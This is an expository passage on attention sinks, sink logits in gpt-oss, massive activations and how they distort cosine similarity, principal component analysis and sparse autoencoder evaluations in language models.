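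A head can also look idle because it gives the first token a lot of weight, even though it is active. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero in two Qwen3 models. Average benchmark scores hardly changed when they did this only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention. When they did it in every head, the average fell from 70.4 to 64.1 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 66.9 to 65.9 in the 14-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's MMLU score fell from 75.4 to 50.3, though they call the drop in the averages negligible. So the first token's value vector matters in some heads, probably those with weaker sinks. This fits another explanation that Su and colleagues review, in which the sink acts as an implicit bias.

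### Sink weight in gpt-oss

With sink logits, researchers can map head activity without looking at value vectors. Fu and colleagues made such maps of both gpt-oss models on 500 school mathematics problems and found that activity was spread less evenly across heads in the larger model. The maps average over all tokens, so they can't distinguish a head that is always half active from one that is fully active on half the tokens. They also cover only one kind of text, and a head that seems inactive on mathematics might be active on computer code, like the Llama 2 head described earlier.

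The maps treat all attention to real tokens as useful. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have several sinks at once, and suggest looking for tokens that combine high attention with small value vectors. Their more general measure of activity is

$$1 - \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}$$

where $S$ contains the sink logit and any real tokens that serve as sinks. The first token would not belong to $S$ in the six dense layers of gpt-oss-20b where Wang found that it still draws attention, because its value vectors there are not small. Nobody has shown what attending to it does for the model.

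The reports on massive activations in gpt-oss-20b may conflict partly because of how they were measured. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports massive activations based on the length of the first token's vector, which can be large even if no single coordinate is extreme. The paper reports the same pattern in the 120-billion-parameter model, though from a single mathematics problem. Plotting the first token's largest coordinates at each layer would show whether any are extreme.

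Researchers who change a model's attention also need to account for the sink. *Heads of Security* (2026) trains gates that bias attention logits to make models resist instructions hidden in untrusted text. In gpt-oss, adding the same bias to every token's logit changes the head's total weight unless the sink logit gets the same bias, so the method gives the sink its own gate. In the example above, adding 2.2 to the logits of all four words would raise their total weight from 0.10 to 0.50. This would make the head's output five times as strong, even if the researcher only meant to redirect its attention.

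### A sink logit as part of a circuit

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. This makes it easier to trace a circuit, the set of connections that performs a particular task. Some of the models had a learned sink logit in each attention head. They report that the sink logits led to cleaner attention circuits without much effect on loss.

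One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, which measures how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 uses this measure as its query. In a flat list, the layer 4 head's logits are far below the sink logit, so it outputs almost nothing. In a nested list, its logits are far above the sink logit, and it adds a signal for the double bracket.

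The sink logit thus lets the strength of a query turn a head on or off. Suppose the head reads 50 tokens that all match its query equally well, and its sink logit is 8. If a stronger query raises every token's logit from 1 to 8, the total weight on the 50 tokens rises from 0.04 to 0.98. Ordinary softmax would give each token a weight of 1/50 in both cases, so an ordinary head would need a real token, such as the first token, to act as the sink.

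Gao and colleagues tested their account of the circuit by predicting where the circuit would fail. In a very long list, averaging over the preceding text dilutes the bracket signal, and, as predicted, the model wrongly closes long nested lists with a single bracket. Long lists cause the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that sink logits help circuit research, because the models are small and extremely sparse and the tasks are simple. In a large model, the sink logit might be easy to read while the reasons a head outputs almost nothing at a particular token remain unclear. The sink logit is the same at every token, so researchers would still have to explain why none of the real tokens matched the head's query there.

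### Cosine similarity and principal components

The residual stream raises a different problem, because a few extreme coordinates can dominate measurements of the whole vector. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two vectors, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose two tokens share an outlier of size $M$ in one coordinate, and their other coordinates are unrelated and have a combined length of $R$. Then

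$$\cos \approx \frac{M^2}{M^2 + R^2}$$

If two tokens' vectors share an outlier coordinate of 100, and their other 767 coordinates have magnitude 1 and are unrelated, their cosine similarity is about 0.93. Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few such dimensions dominate the similarity between tokens' vectors in language models, as Delisle and Tan (2026) note in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

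An outlier dimension distorts the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens, while a massive activation distorts it only for pairs that include a sink token. The off-by-one softmax did not remove GPT-2's outlier dimensions, and gpt-oss has them too, so researchers should check for this distortion before relying on cosine similarity in such models.

A massive activation at a single token matters much more for principal component analysis, which looks for the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves that one very long vector forces a dominant direction. If $c$ is the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the leading direction accounts for at least this share of the total squared length:

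$$\frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

$\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. If the first token has length 1,000 and 999 others have length 10, then $c$ is about 10, and the leading direction has at least 91% of the total even if $\alpha$ is zero. The result applies to uncentered vectors. Principal component analysis first centers the vectors by subtracting their average, which would change little in this example. But centering would remove an outlier dimension that has the same value at every token, so such a dimension can distort cosine similarities without affecting the principal components.

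### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses. Delisle and Tan trained these autoencoders on middle layers of ten language models, with up to 64 active features per token. The first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, which they attribute to massive activations.

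This can make a poor autoencoder look excellent. If the first component holds a share $w$ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{total unexplained share} \approx (1-w) \times \text{unexplained share of the rest}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

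The autoencoder features that seem most important are less likely than others to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in the retrained autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

For example, an autoencoder can rebuild the two-dimensional vector (100, 0) with one feature in the direction (1, 0), or with two features, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each at strength 100, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions are exact, and training may produce either. Removing one of the two features leaves (50, −87) or (50, 87), which adds an error of size 87 in the second coordinate, where the original vector was zero. Delisle and Tan found that such errors outside the first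 component account for most of the damage.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the first component before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur between runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Leaving out the first token of each text is a simpler remedy, but its effect depends on where the outliers are. It cut the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen's remaining outliers may come from a few later tokens with massive activations. This is at least as likely as an outlier dimension that is constant across tokens, because the autoencoders subtract the average vector, which would remove such a dimension.

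OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) rescales every token's vector to length 1 before training, which stops a few very long vectors from dominating the error. For OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, Delisle and Tan found that, in the original units, the unexplained share outside the first component was 10.9 times the total unexplained share. After rescaling, the ratio was 1.03. But rescaling can't remove an outlier dimension, because the same coordinate still dominates each rescaled vector.

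None of the ten language models has sink logits, so the study doesn't show whether sink logits would make autoencoders more reliable. The closest comparison is DINOv2, the vision model mentioned earlier. Registers, extra tokens that can hold the extreme values instead, cut the first component's share of variance in the image patches from 96% to about 4%, and the gap between the two error measures nearly disappeared.

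Removing the outliers may improve the measurements more than the features, though. When Delisle and Tan subtracted the first component in DINOv2 without registers, 33.3% of the rest was unexplained, only slightly less than the 34.4% when they subtracted a random direction. In the language models, the same correction made the top-ranked features much more stable, but 32% to 56% of all features still did not recur from one training run to the next.
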